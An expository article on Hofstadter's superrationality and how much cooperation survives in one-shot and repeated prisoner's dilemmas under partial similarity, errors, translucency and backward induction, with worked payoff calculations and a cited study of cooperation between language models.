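# How well cooperation in repeated games survives imperfect superrationality

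## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and superrational reasoning

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Superrationality is a way of reasoning about such games that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed in 1983. A superrational player assumes that anyone who reasons in the same way about a symmetric problem will make the same choice, and so makes the choice that would be best if everyone made it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that choice is to cooperate. The idea is outside mainstream game theory, where the usual advice for a single round is to defect.

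Few players fit the assumption of superrationality exactly. They resemble each other only in part, are unsure how the other player thinks, have limited memory and computing power, and make mistakes. How much cooperation survives depends on which of these imperfections are present, whether the players will meet again, and what counts as survival.

### A single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the game in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The game has two moves, cooperate and defect, and four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, P the punishment when both defect, T the temptation for defecting on a cooperator, and S the "sucker's"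 payoff for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

Let T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The table shows what a player earns for each move.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. Either way the defector is better off by 1, the cost she saves by not cooperating, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. To reach this conclusion, a player needs to know only her own payoffs, not whether the other player is rational.

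A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could gain 1 by defecting while the other cooperates.

Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, adds the condition that R exceed the average of T and S. Without it, two players who took turns exploiting each other could do better than two steady cooperators. Here the average is 1 and R is 2, so players who take turns do worse than steady cooperators.

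### Repetition

When the same players meet again and remember what happened, defecting now can lower a player's later payoffs. The effect depends largely on how the game ends. In a finitely repeated game, both players know the number of rounds in advance, and reasoning from the last round to the first (backward induction) leads them to defect in every round. In an indefinitely repeated game, each round is followed by another with probability δ, the continuation probability, so no round is certain to be the last. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is two when δ is 0.5 and ten when δ is 0.9. The mathematics is the same for an endless game in which players discount the next round's payoffs by the factor δ. John Nash already made this point in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment.

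A strategy in a repeated game is a rule for what to do after any history of play. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player using the trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Nash described the trigger strategy in the same comments. It often appears in the literature as GRIM, and Hofstadter calls it Massive Retaliatory Strike. Tit for tat became famous through a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which fourteen submitted programs and one that moved at random played each other for 200 rounds at a time. Tit for tat won, and it was the shortest program entered.

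Whether the trigger strategy can hold cooperation together comes down to one comparison. Suppose the other player uses it. Cooperating in every round earns R + δR + δ²R + …, which sums to R/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

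δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. At that value the game lasts 1.5 rounds on average, so steady cooperation brings 2 × 1.5 = 3, the same as a single successful defection. At δ = 0.9, cooperating brings 20 and defecting brings 3. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the expected number of remaining rounds is the same at every round the players reach. The punishment is also credible, because once each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best either can do.

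Tit for tat has the same threshold here. A player who faces it can also alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, but this is no better than always cooperating if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is again 1/3 with these payoffs. Tit for tat has a weakness that the trigger strategy lacks. If one of two tit-for-tat players were to defect once, the other would do better to let it pass than to retaliate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because retaliation sets off an endless exchange of defections. With these payoffs, letting it pass is better for every δ above 1/3, the same range in which tit for tat is supposed to sustain cooperation.

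According to the folk theorem of repeated games, if δ is close enough to 1, then for any fraction between 0 and 1 there is a Nash equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in about that fraction of the rounds. This includes 0, because the best response to a player who always defects is to always defect. So repetition makes cooperation possible, but two perfectly rational players who expect a long future may still defect in every round.

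### Hofstadter's argument

Hofstadter argued for cooperation even when the game is played only once. In a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he describes writing to twenty friends and asking each to choose once between cooperating and defecting. Each friend's choice would apply against all nineteen others, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0 for T, R, P and S. Each would collect $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Most defected. Hofstadter thought they had missed the following argument.

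1. The problem is symmetric. Every player faces the same payoffs with the same information, and every player knows it.
2. The players decide by reasoning alone, and an argument that is valid for one of them is valid for all. Equal reasoners therefore reach equal answers.
3. Only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice can then occur: all cooperate, or all defect.
4. Each player, looking only to her own earnings, prefers the outcome in which all cooperate.

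A player who accepts the premises should therefore cooperate. In the two-player game above, the player is choosing between 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, because no pair of equal reasoners can reach the payoffs of 3 and −1.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Hofstadter compares the players to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13 and get 39 without communicating. A child who first writes 49 and then corrects her mistake changes only her belief about what the other child wrote. Similarly, a player's decision to cooperate has no effect on the other players, but she can infer from it what they will decide or have already decided. Hofstadter holds that she can do this even when their answers are already in sealed envelopes on her desk. His critics deny that such evidence is a reason to act, so the dispute is about how choices relate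 to evidence.

The argument requires each player not only to be rational but also to rely on the others' rationality, on the others' relying on everyone's rationality, and so on without end. Hofstadter's recursive definition includes this requirement, since superrational players take into account that they belong to a group of superrational players. He intends them to grasp the whole regress in one step by seeing that the situation is symmetric, whereas a player who reasoned through it level by level would never finish.

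Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, formalizes the idea for symmetric games only. A "Hofstadter equilibrium" is an outcome where all players use the same strategy and are paid at least as much as in any other such outcome. In the payoff table, a player who reasons as Nash did holds the other's column fixed and looks for the best row in it, while a superrational player looks only along the diagonal. The two kinds of reasoning can also lead to different outcomes outside the prisoner's dilemma. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, the Nash equilibria have one driver swerving and the other going straight, while the Hofstadter equilibrium has both swerving. Hofstadter himself worked from examples and, according to a page on the discussion site LessWrong, never published a full theory.

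If both players cooperate with the same probability, they do best in this game by cooperating for certain. Suppose each cooperates independently with probability p. With probability p² both cooperate and each earns 2. With probability p(1 − p) a given player exploits the other and earns 3, and with the same probability she is exploited and loses 1. Mutual defection earns 0. Her expected payoff is therefore 2p² + 2p(1 − p) = 2p, which is highest when p = 1. For his own payoffs Hofstadter finds 1 + 3p − p², which is also highest at p = 1. More generally, certain cooperation is the best common choice whenever R is at least the average of T and S, which is also the condition that makes taking turns unprofitable.

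Players who only partly resemble each other fall between the Nash player, who treats the other's choice as fixed, and the superrational player, who treats it as identical to her own. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between language models, defines an equilibrium with an adjustable degree of similarity. At 0 it coincides with Nash equilibrium, and at 1 the players choose as exact copies of one another would.

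### Cooperation with and without punishment

Two trigger players at δ = 0.9 and two superrational players in a single round each earn 2 per round, and an observer who saw only one round could not tell the pairs apart. But they cooperate for very different reasons. A trigger player cooperates because she would lose more later by defecting than she would gain now. She needs a sufficiently likely future and a way to see what the other player did. The other player's motives and habits of thought can be quite different from hers, as long as that player also responds to the threat. A superrational player needs no future rounds or record of past moves, but she does need the other player to resemble her, and enough assurance that this is so.

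A case from Hofstadter's column on the repeated game shows how threat-based and superrational reasons to cooperate differ. Two traders exchange goods every month and have cooperated for years. One of them secretly learns that the other will soon die. She no longer has a threat-based reason to cooperate, and if she cares only for her own gain, she will defect. The superrational argument does not give her a reason to cooperate either, because she knows something her partner does not and the problem is no longer symmetric. If both knew that an exchange was their last, neither could punish the other afterward, but two superrational traders would still cooperate.

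Superrational players can also apply their argument to a repeated game as a whole, by asking which strategy would be best if both adopted it. No common strategy earns each player more than 2 per round on average, since a round is worth 4 to the pair when both cooperate, 2 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. Many strategies reach that maximum, including unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and trigger strategies. The choice among them makes no difference to perfect superrational reasoners, but it matters a great deal once something goes wrong.

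### Four ways of falling short

Cooperation fails most simply when the opponent does not reason superrationally. The argument for cooperating applies only between superrational players, so a superrational player who recognises an ordinary Nash player will defect and earn 0. But if she mistakes the opponent for a superrational player and cooperates, she earns −1 and the opponent earns 3.

Sometimes both players reason superrationally but neither can tell that the other does. Hofstadter calls the danger "reverberant doubt" and illustrates it with a puzzle by Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If anyone pushes, those who pushed get $100 and the rest get nothing. Hofstadter imagines a player who wavers a little because she suspects that one of the others might. She infers that everybody is wavering, and the doubt grows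 until they all push.

If each of the nineteen other players has an independent 1% chance of pushing the button, refraining is still worth about $826 on average, compared with a sure $100 for pushing. Refraining remains the better choice until that chance passes roughly 11%. A small doubt therefore gives a player who maximises expected money no reason to push, and the cascade should not start. It starts only if players react to the risk more strongly than its size warrants, or if their doubt was large to begin with. Cooperation is also easier in the button game than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is sure that the others will refrain has no reason to push.

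Limited memory and computation restrict how far players can reason. A player who tries to predict an opponent by working through the opponent's prediction of her, and so on, has to stop somewhere, and her answer may depend on where she stops. The standard strategies need little memory. Tit for tat requires only the other player's last move, and a trigger player has to remember only whether the other has ever defected. Limits on reasoning can even help cooperation. Nash suspected that people would not reach the equilibrium of constant defection in a hundred-round game because they cannot reason backwards through so many moves.

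Even players who reason flawlessly can make errors. A player may intend to cooperate and defect by accident, or may misread the other's cooperation as defection. In a single round between superrational players, this does little harm. If each carries out her intention with probability 0.99, the formula 2p gives an expected payoff of 1.98, a loss of 1%. Trigger players lose far more from the same errors, because one accident ends cooperation for good. If two players each slip 1% of the time, the first accident comes on average around the fiftieth round.

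### Three meanings of robustness

Cooperation can be robust in the sense that it remains an equilibrium after an imperfection enters: no player gains by abandoning it alone. The trigger strategy does well on this test. Let each move go wrong with probability e, in the cooperative phase and the punishment phase alike, and let both players see the moves actually made. By the formula 2p, a cooperating pair earns 2(1 − e) each per round and a punishing pair 2e. Cooperation survives any given round with probability (1 − e)². The advantage of still being in the cooperative phase, summed over the rest of the game, is therefore

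W = 2(1 − 2e)/(1 − δ(1 − e)²).

A player who intends to cooperate has no reason to change her mind as long as δ(1 − e)W is at least 1, the amount she would save by defecting, which means δ ≥ 1/((1 − e)(3 − 5e)). This threshold is 1/3 without errors, as before, and rises only to about 0.342 with errors in 1% of moves.

Errors also greatly reduce the trigger strategy's payoff. With δ = 0.99, the players expect a hundred rounds, and without errors each collects 200 on average. With errors in 1% of moves, each collects about 68, although the trigger strategy is still comfortably an equilibrium. Tit for tat loses less in long games, but still a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the long-run average for two error-prone tit-for-tat players as (R + P + S + T)/4, which here is 1 per round, half the payoff from full cooperation. Any error rate above zero and below one half leads to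 the same average if the game lasts long enough.

A third sense of robustness is a population's resistance to invasion. A large group whose members all use the same cooperative strategy resists invasion if a few newcomers with a different strategy earn less than the residents and so fail to spread. Players who cooperate unconditionally in single rounds earn 2, while a defector among them earns 3, so defection spreads even if it starts with one newcomer.

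Trigger players with δ = 0.9 are much harder to exploit, since a newcomer who always defects earns 3 per match against them, while they earn 20 from each other. But unconditional cooperators also earn 20 against trigger players, so nothing drives them out, and their numbers can grow by chance. A constant defector earns 30 against an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 17/27 of the population (about 63%), a rare defector earns more than anyone else.

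## How much correlation between players cooperation needs

Perfectly superrational players cooperate in a single round because each expects the other to make the same choice. When players are only partly alike, one may defect while the other cooperates. Whether a player should defect depends on how likely the other player is to defect if she does.

### Similarity equilibrium

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* quantifies that likelihood as the similarity s, the probability, from one player's point of view, that the other changes strategy in the same way as she does. (The paper calls this probability b, but here b stands for the benefit of cooperation.) Suppose both players follow the same strategy x, which may be mixed, meaning that it picks a move at random with fixed probabilities. One player considers switching to another strategy y, and expects the other to switch to y with probability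 s and stay with x with probability 1 − s. The pair is in a similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise her expected payoff under these assumptions.

At s = 0 the other player never follows, so she compares her strategies against a fixed x, as in a Nash equilibrium. At s = 1 he always follows, so she compares the payoffs when both play x with the payoffs when both play y, as in Hofstadter's argument.

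For the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, the values in between take one line of algebra. Let both players cooperate with probability x, and let one of them consider cooperating with probability y instead. The other then cooperates with probability (1 − s)x + sy. She receives 3 whenever he cooperates and pays 1 whenever she does, so she expects

3[(1 − s)x + sy] − y = 3(1 − s)x + (3s − 1)y.

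Only the last term depends on her choice. If s is above 1/3, a higher y always raises her expected payoff, and full cooperation is the only equilibrium. If s is below 1/3, full defection is the only equilibrium. At exactly 1/3, every common probability of cooperating is an equilibrium. So cooperation can survive in a single round even when each player thinks the other is twice as likely to stay put as to follow her. The threshold is c/b, because cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 for certain and raises it by 3 with probability s. Evolutionary biologists know the same condition as Hamilton's rule, with relatedness in place of similarity.

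The trigger strategy in the repeated game also needed a continuation probability δ of 1/3, because the two conditions have the same form. A player who faces a trigger strategy compares R with (1 − δ)T + δP, and a player who faces a similar opponent compares R with (1 − s)T + sP. Both are deterred from defecting by the loss of the other player's cooperation, which comes in later rounds against a trigger strategy and in the same round against a similar opponent.

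A short future and a weak resemblance can therefore support each other. Suppose two trigger players have similarity s, and one of them considers defecting for good. With probability s the other does the same and both earn nothing. Otherwise she earns 3 once. Staying with the trigger strategy is worth 2/(1 − δ), so she stays if

(1 − s)(1 − δ) ≤ 2/3.

At s = 0.2 this requires a δ of only 1/6, half of what players with no similarity need. A player could instead defect once and go back to cooperating if the other player defected too. Deterring that plan as well requires a δ of at least 1/5. Neither a similarity of 0.2 nor a continuation probability of 0.2 would be enough to sustain cooperation alone.

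The similarity s depends on whether one player's choice would change if the other's did, not on how often their choices match. Two ordinary Nash players defect in every round, so they always agree, but their similarity can still be 0, because if one of them cooperated, the other would defect anyway. A long record of agreement is evidence of similarity only if the players also changed their behaviour together.

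### Payoffs that open a gap

With the payoffs above, defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other player does. With Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Players must therefore be more similar to keep cooperation stable than to make mutual defection unstable.

Suppose the players must choose a move outright. If both are cooperating, a player who switches to defection expects 5(1 − s) + s = 5 − 4s, which is no better than the 3 from cooperating if s is at least 1/2. If both are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation expects 3s, which is no better than the 1 from defecting if s is at most 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, neither outcome is stable. At s = 0.4, for example, a cooperator expects 3.4 from switching to defection, and a defector expects 1.2 from switching to cooperation.

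The definition of similarity equilibrium also allows mixed strategies, and these change the answer. If a player moves from mutual cooperation to defecting with a small probability ε, she gains 2 when she alone defects, which happens with probability about ε, and loses 3 when the other alone defects, which happens with probability about sε. The chance that both defect at once is negligible. The change raises her expected payoff if 2 is more than 3s, so mutual cooperation is stable only if s is at least 2/3. If she instead moves from mutual defection to cooperating with probability ε, she loses 1 with probability about ε and gains 4 with probability about sε, so mutual defection is stable only if s is at most 1/4.

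When the similarity s is between 1/4 and 2/3, the only equilibrium has each player cooperating with probability (4s − 1)/(1 + s), which rises continuously from 0 to 1 over that range. At s = 1/2 the players cooperate two thirds of the time, and by Hofstadter's formula 1 + 3p − p² each earns about 2.56, compared with 3 for full cooperation and 1 for full defection. With these payoffs, cooperation declines gradually as similarity falls, whereas with a constant cost of cooperating it drops abruptly at a single value of s.

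### What the other player does when he does not follow

In a similarity equilibrium, a player who does not follow carries on as before. A player may instead reason more simply that the other will make the same choice as hers with probability s, but then she has to assume what he does with the remaining probability 1 − s. Most language models given similarity scores assumed that he would defect, though a few assumed that he would do the opposite of whatever they did.

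The assumption can double the threshold. If he does the opposite, cooperating yields 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1 under the running payoffs and defecting yields 3(1 − s), so cooperating is at least as good only if s is 2/3 or more. The table gives the similarity at which choosing cooperation outright becomes worthwhile.

| If the other player does not match her, he | T, R, P, S = 3, 2, 0, −1 | T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 |
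|---|---|---|
| defects | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| cooperates | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| does the opposite | 2/3 | 5/7 |

The jump in the last row comes mostly from a change of scale. If the other player does the opposite whenever he does not match her, then at s = 1/2 he is equally likely to cooperate whatever she does. Her decision depends on how much more likely he is to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects. When a player who does not match her ignores her choice, this difference is s. When he does the opposite, it is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, which reaches 1/3 at s = 2/3. Under the running payoffs, she should cooperate in every row if doing so raises the probability that he cooperates by at least 1/3. A similarity score of 60% is therefore enough if a player who does not match her ignores her choice, since the difference is 0.6, but too low if he does the opposite, since it is then only 0.2.

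### More players and more moves

For games with n players, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* proves that no player in a similarity equilibrium earns less than the best common strategy would pay her, minus 1 − s^(n−1) times the gap between her highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Suppose a player switches to the best common strategy, and each of the others follows independently with probability s. All n − 1 of them follow with probability s^(n−1), and she then earns the best common payoff. Otherwise, she falls short of it by at most the gap. Since no switch is profitable in equilibrium, she must already earn at least as much as she would expect from switching.

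At s = 0.95, two players can each lose at most 5% of the payoff range. Under the running payoffs the range is 4, so each is guaranteed at least 1.8, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. With 20 players, 0.95^19 is about 0.38, so the possible loss grows to 62% of the range. If each of the 20 plays the running game against all the others, as in Hofstadter's trial, payoffs run from −19 to 57 and the possible loss is about 47. Universal cooperation gives each player 38, so the limit on losses no longer guarantees a positive payoff.

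The limit has to hold for every symmetric game, however, and this one needs far less correlation. Each further partner adds a cost of 1 and an expected benefit of 3s, so the threshold remains 1/3 for any number of players. In a public goods game, where a factor m multiplies all contributions and the players share the result equally, the threshold is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). With m = 1.5, it is 1/3 for two players, 1/2 for three and about 0.65 for twenty, and it never passes 2/3. It rises because a contributor gets back a smaller share of her own contribution in a larger group.

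Some superrational solutions hold only approximately when the similarity s between players is slightly below 1. In chicken, mutual swerving is an equilibrium only at s = 1. Suppose each driver loses 10 in a crash, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves takes 1 from the one who swerves. At s = 0.95, each driver goes straight about once in 390 games.

Other games have no similarity equilibrium for some intermediate values of s. One example is rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for matching, 2 for winning and −2 for losing. Similarity favors settling on a single move, since an opponent who follows will then match it. But if both players have settled on rock, switching to paper yields 2 if the opponent stays and 1 if the opponent follows, while staying yields only 1. The same problem arises with paper and scissors, so no equilibrium exists for any s strictly between 0 and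 1.

The traveler's dilemma has a narrower gap. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. When s is between 2/5 and 1/2, a player gains by switching to 5 if both name 2, and by going one lower if both name any higher number. The theory then makes no prediction about what the players will do. Every symmetric game with two players and two moves has an equilibrium at every s, so the prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem as long as mixed strategies are allowed.

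### Groups in which only some are superrational

In a group, whether a player should cooperate depends on her total similarity to the others, so she need not resemble them all equally. Suppose each of 20 players meets every other player in a pair, with the payoffs of the running example. A player who cooperates with everyone loses 19 and gains 3 for each player who cooperates because she does. She should cooperate if her similarities to the 19 others add up to at least 19/3, or about 6.3. A similarity of 1/3 to everyone is enough, and so are seven exact counterparts if the other twelve players have no similarity to her. A superrational player who knows that only some of the others reason as she does is in effect choosing for a bloc, which needs at least eight members, including her, for cooperation to be worthwhile.

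The bloc also needs at least eight members under Hofstadter's payoffs if everyone outside it defects. Eight cooperators earn $21 each, more than the $19 they would each earn if all twenty players defected, while seven would earn only $18 each. The bloc must be larger if some outsiders cooperate regardless of what it does, because a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. With six such outsiders, the bloc needs ten members.

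Six of Hofstadter's twenty friends cooperated. They received $15 each, and the fourteen defectors received $43 each. With two more cooperators, each cooperator would have received more than the $19 that everyone gets if all twenty defect. Yet none of the defectors could have gained by being the only one to switch, since a seventh cooperator would have received $18 instead of $43.

The six cooperators were probably not a superrational bloc. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather be cheated than cheat. Charles Brenner did not want an international magazine to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Hofstadter complained that the cooperators he heard from had made the right choice for the wrong reasons. The trial therefore shows how rarely clever people found his argument for themselves in 1983, but it is little evidence of how people who accept the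 argument would behave.

Scott Buresh came closest to the argument and still defected. He assumed that everyone else had thought the same things he had. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, concluded that six or seven people would cooperate, and worked out that defecting against that number would earn him about three times as much as cooperating. He used his resemblance to the others to estimate how many would cooperate, but did not consider how his decision to defect should change that estimate.

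### Superrational types and translucent players

Similarity equilibrium takes s as given, without explaining why a player would expect others to follow her. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, start from players' beliefs instead. In game theory, a player's type is a full description of her beliefs, including those about the other players' types. A player with a superrational type is certain that all the others share her type and that they will all play the same action, one that gives the highest payoff if everyone plays it.

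These beliefs alone do not lead to cooperation. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so an ordinary maximizer would defect. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore add the condition that the player takes the action she expects from the others. They prove that if every player has these beliefs and meets this condition, and only one action is best when everyone plays it, then everyone plays that action. The result depends mostly on the added condition, which is the step that critics of superrationality reject.

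The action also has to be unique. If two actions would be equally good for everyone, two players can each be certain that everyone will choose the same action and still choose different ones. A player must be certain that her opponent shares her type. If she is only 99% sure, she is not a superrational type, and the theorem does not apply to her.

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) allows for partial dependence in another way. Standard theory treats players as opaque, so one player's change of plan doesn't affect what the others do. A translucent player believes that if she changes her plan, the others might notice and change theirs. In the paper's example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a firm a small gain r and imposes a large penalty p on the other. The firm's board discusses the decision in private, but with probability ε the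 news leaks, and the firm expects the other to sue in response. Not suing is then better if εp is greater than r. Under the running payoffs, r is 1 and p is 3, so the chance of a leak has to exceed 1/3 for not suing to be better.

The general theory of Halpern and Pass allows any belief about how others would react to a change of strategy. It requires players to be rational given their beliefs, to believe that the others would stay rational even if they themselves switched strategies, to believe that the others believe this, and so on. These requirements rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative, a test applied repeatedly to the strategies that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can bring 2 and defecting can bring as little as 0, so the theory permits cooperation. It also permits defection, so it does not recommend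 cooperation. If players believe that nobody would react, only defection remains.

Singling out cooperation requires stronger assumptions. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, assumes that players would correctly predict each other whatever they chose. He removes every outcome that gives some player less than she could guarantee herself, then repeats this with the remaining outcomes. Under the running payoffs, a player can guarantee herself 0, so the first round removes the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other. Only matching choices then remain, so cooperating guarantees 2, and the second round removes mutual defection. The method also applies to asymmetric games, but in some of them it removes every outcome.

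*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) gives a numerical threshold for cooperation between translucent players. A player who intends to cooperate believes that the other will cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she defected instead, he would notice with probability α and defect in return. Her expected payoff is 3β − 1 from cooperating and 3(1 − α)β from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good if αβ ≥ 1/3.

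If she is sure that the other player intends to cooperate, she needs an α of only 1/3, the same threshold as for similarity. If she thinks the chances are even, she needs an α of 2/3, and if β is below 1/3, no degree of translucency is enough. With similarity, the threshold under these payoffs does not depend on what she expects the other player to do. Detection can only turn a cooperator into a defector, whereas a similar player would also switch from defection to cooperation if she did. A similarity above 1/3 can therefore start cooperation between two defectors, while this kind of translucency can only protect cooperation that she already expects.

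Capraro and Halpern offer translucency as an explanation of why people cooperate in anonymous experiments. In daily life, others often notice when someone wavers about cooperating, and people may bring that expectation into the laboratory. The explanation requires only that they believe others would notice, even though in an anonymous experiment nobody can. It fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit of cooperating is larger and the cost smaller.

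### The causal objection

One of Hofstadter's defectors, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over his choice because he wanted to cooperate but could not justify it. He reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Causal decision theory generalizes this reasoning by valuing an action only for what it causes. Under this rule, defecting is always better by the 1 it saves, however similar the players are, so a causal reasoner defects even against an exact copy of herself.

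Under evidential decision theory, a player values an action by what she should expect on learning that she has taken it. She therefore assigns one probability to the other player cooperating if she cooperates and another if she defects, and she cooperates if the first is higher by at least 1/3. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* acknowledges that its equilibrium requires some reasoning of this kind. It presents the equilibrium as a model of how players behave and leaves open how an ideally rational player should decide.

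The economist Ken Binmore, whom *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality* describes as a leading defender of maximizing choice, calls the superrational argument the fallacy of the twins. Twins who reason alike will make the same choice, but according to the objection, a twin who is still deciding cannot use this fact to rule out the two outcomes in which their choices differ. She has to compare all her options to find out what is rational, and if that comparison favours defection, both twins will defect.

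Hofstadter answers that a player who defects hoping to exploit the other's cooperation undermines her own reason for defecting. He imagines that you and your friend Jane have nearly identical taste in music, and that there are two concerts on the same evening. You prefer one concert but would love Jane to go to the other and report on it. The closer her taste is to yours, the more useful her report would be, but the less likely she is to choose the other concert. Likewise, the better your grounds for thinking that the other player reasons as you do, the less you can expect him to cooperate while you defect.

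This reply shows that a player can't expect to earn 3 by defecting against her copy, but it doesn't refute the causal argument for defecting. A causal reasoner can accept that her copy will defect if she does. She expects to earn 0, and she still thinks that cooperating would have earned her −1. Evidential reasoners can point out that two of them earn 2 each, while two causal reasoners earn 0. The causal reasoner replies that the evidential players are lucky in their partners, and that either of them could have earned 3 by defecting. The two sides disagree about what "could have" means when both players follow the same reasoning, and the payoffs can't resolve that disagreement.

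Translucency largely avoids the dispute. If the other player might learn of a planned defection in time to respond, defecting can affect what he does, and a causal reasoner has to count that effect. She can therefore accept the condition αβ ≥ 1/3, provided she believes her plan might leak. The amount of correlation matters to her only if some channel carries information about her choice to the other player before he acts.

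## Common knowledge of rationality and the last round

A causal reasoner defects against her own copy in a single round. In a repeated game she may still cooperate, because defecting now could lose her the other player's cooperation later. If both players know which round is the last, she doesn't have this reason to cooperate in that round, and according to the backward induction argument, she then doesn't have it in any earlier round either. The argument depends on what the players know about each other's rationality. It also assumes that rational players defect in the last round, which superrational players do not accept.

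### Ten rounds, counted backwards

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds with the payoffs from the running example. In round 10 neither has any future cooperation to protect, so each saves 1 by defecting, whatever happened before. In round 9 both can foresee that they will defect in round 10 however they play now, so cooperating gains them nothing later and defecting saves each of them 1. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Both players earn 0, although steady cooperation would have earned them 20 each.

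Each step back requires more knowledge. To defect in round 10, a player only has to be rational. To defect in round 9, she must also expect the other player to be rational in round 10. To defect in round 8, she must also expect that in round 9 he will expect her to be rational in round 10. By round 1, the argument needs nine layers of expectation. Common knowledge of rationality provides all of them, since it means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

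The same outcome follows more directly from Nash equilibrium. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that in any finite repetition of the prisoner's dilemma, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection at every stage. So does every correlated equilibrium, in which players may base their moves on signals from a common source. If there were a last round in which anyone cooperated, a player who cooperated there could instead defect in that round and all later ones. She would gain 1 at once and lose nothing afterwards, since a defector never earns less than 0 in a round. So no round can be the last one with cooperation, which means no one ever cooperates.

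### Aumann's theorem

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if the players of a game of perfect information have common knowledge of rationality, they reach the backward-induction outcome. A game has perfect information if players move one at a time and see all earlier moves.

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out Aumann's model in detail. The model has a set of possible states of the world, each of which fixes a complete strategy for every player, including what she would do at positions that play never reaches. A player is rational at a position if she knows of no other strategy that would earn her more from there on. Aumann requires her to be rational at all of her positions, even those she knows play will not reach, and calls this substantive rationality.

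The proof follows the informal argument. The player at a last position makes her best move, everyone knows this, and so the player before her makes the best move given hers. Venanzio Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, proved the theorem again in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The dispute is therefore about what the assumptions mean and whether players could satisfy them.

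The theorem does not directly cover the prisoner's dilemma, because both players move at once. One remedy is to let one player move first in each round and show the other her move. The theorem also requires backward induction to pick a single move at every position, so it excludes certain ties between payoffs. The game meets this requirement because defecting is better by 1 at each step. In this sequential version, common knowledge of rationality leads both players to defect in every round.

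If the moves stay simultaneous, knowing that the other player is rational is not enough in many games to work out his move. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* shows that if two players know each other's payoffs, rationality and conjectures (what each expects the other to do), the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players don't need to know each other's conjectures, because once the later rounds are settled, defecting is better against either move. But the argument for defecting does assume that one player's move would stay the same if the other changed hers.

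### A move that rationality ruled out

Suppose one player cooperates in round 1, although backward induction predicted defection. Should the other still expect him to defect in all nine remaining rounds?

The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden argue that she need not. The traditional argument relies on players believing that they will be rational in later rounds, and Pettit and Sugden regard this belief as unjustified, according to *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999). *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim and Brunnschweiler, 2022) reports that they also think real players might cooperate to signal that they are willing to continue. Both players might then play tit for tat for a while.

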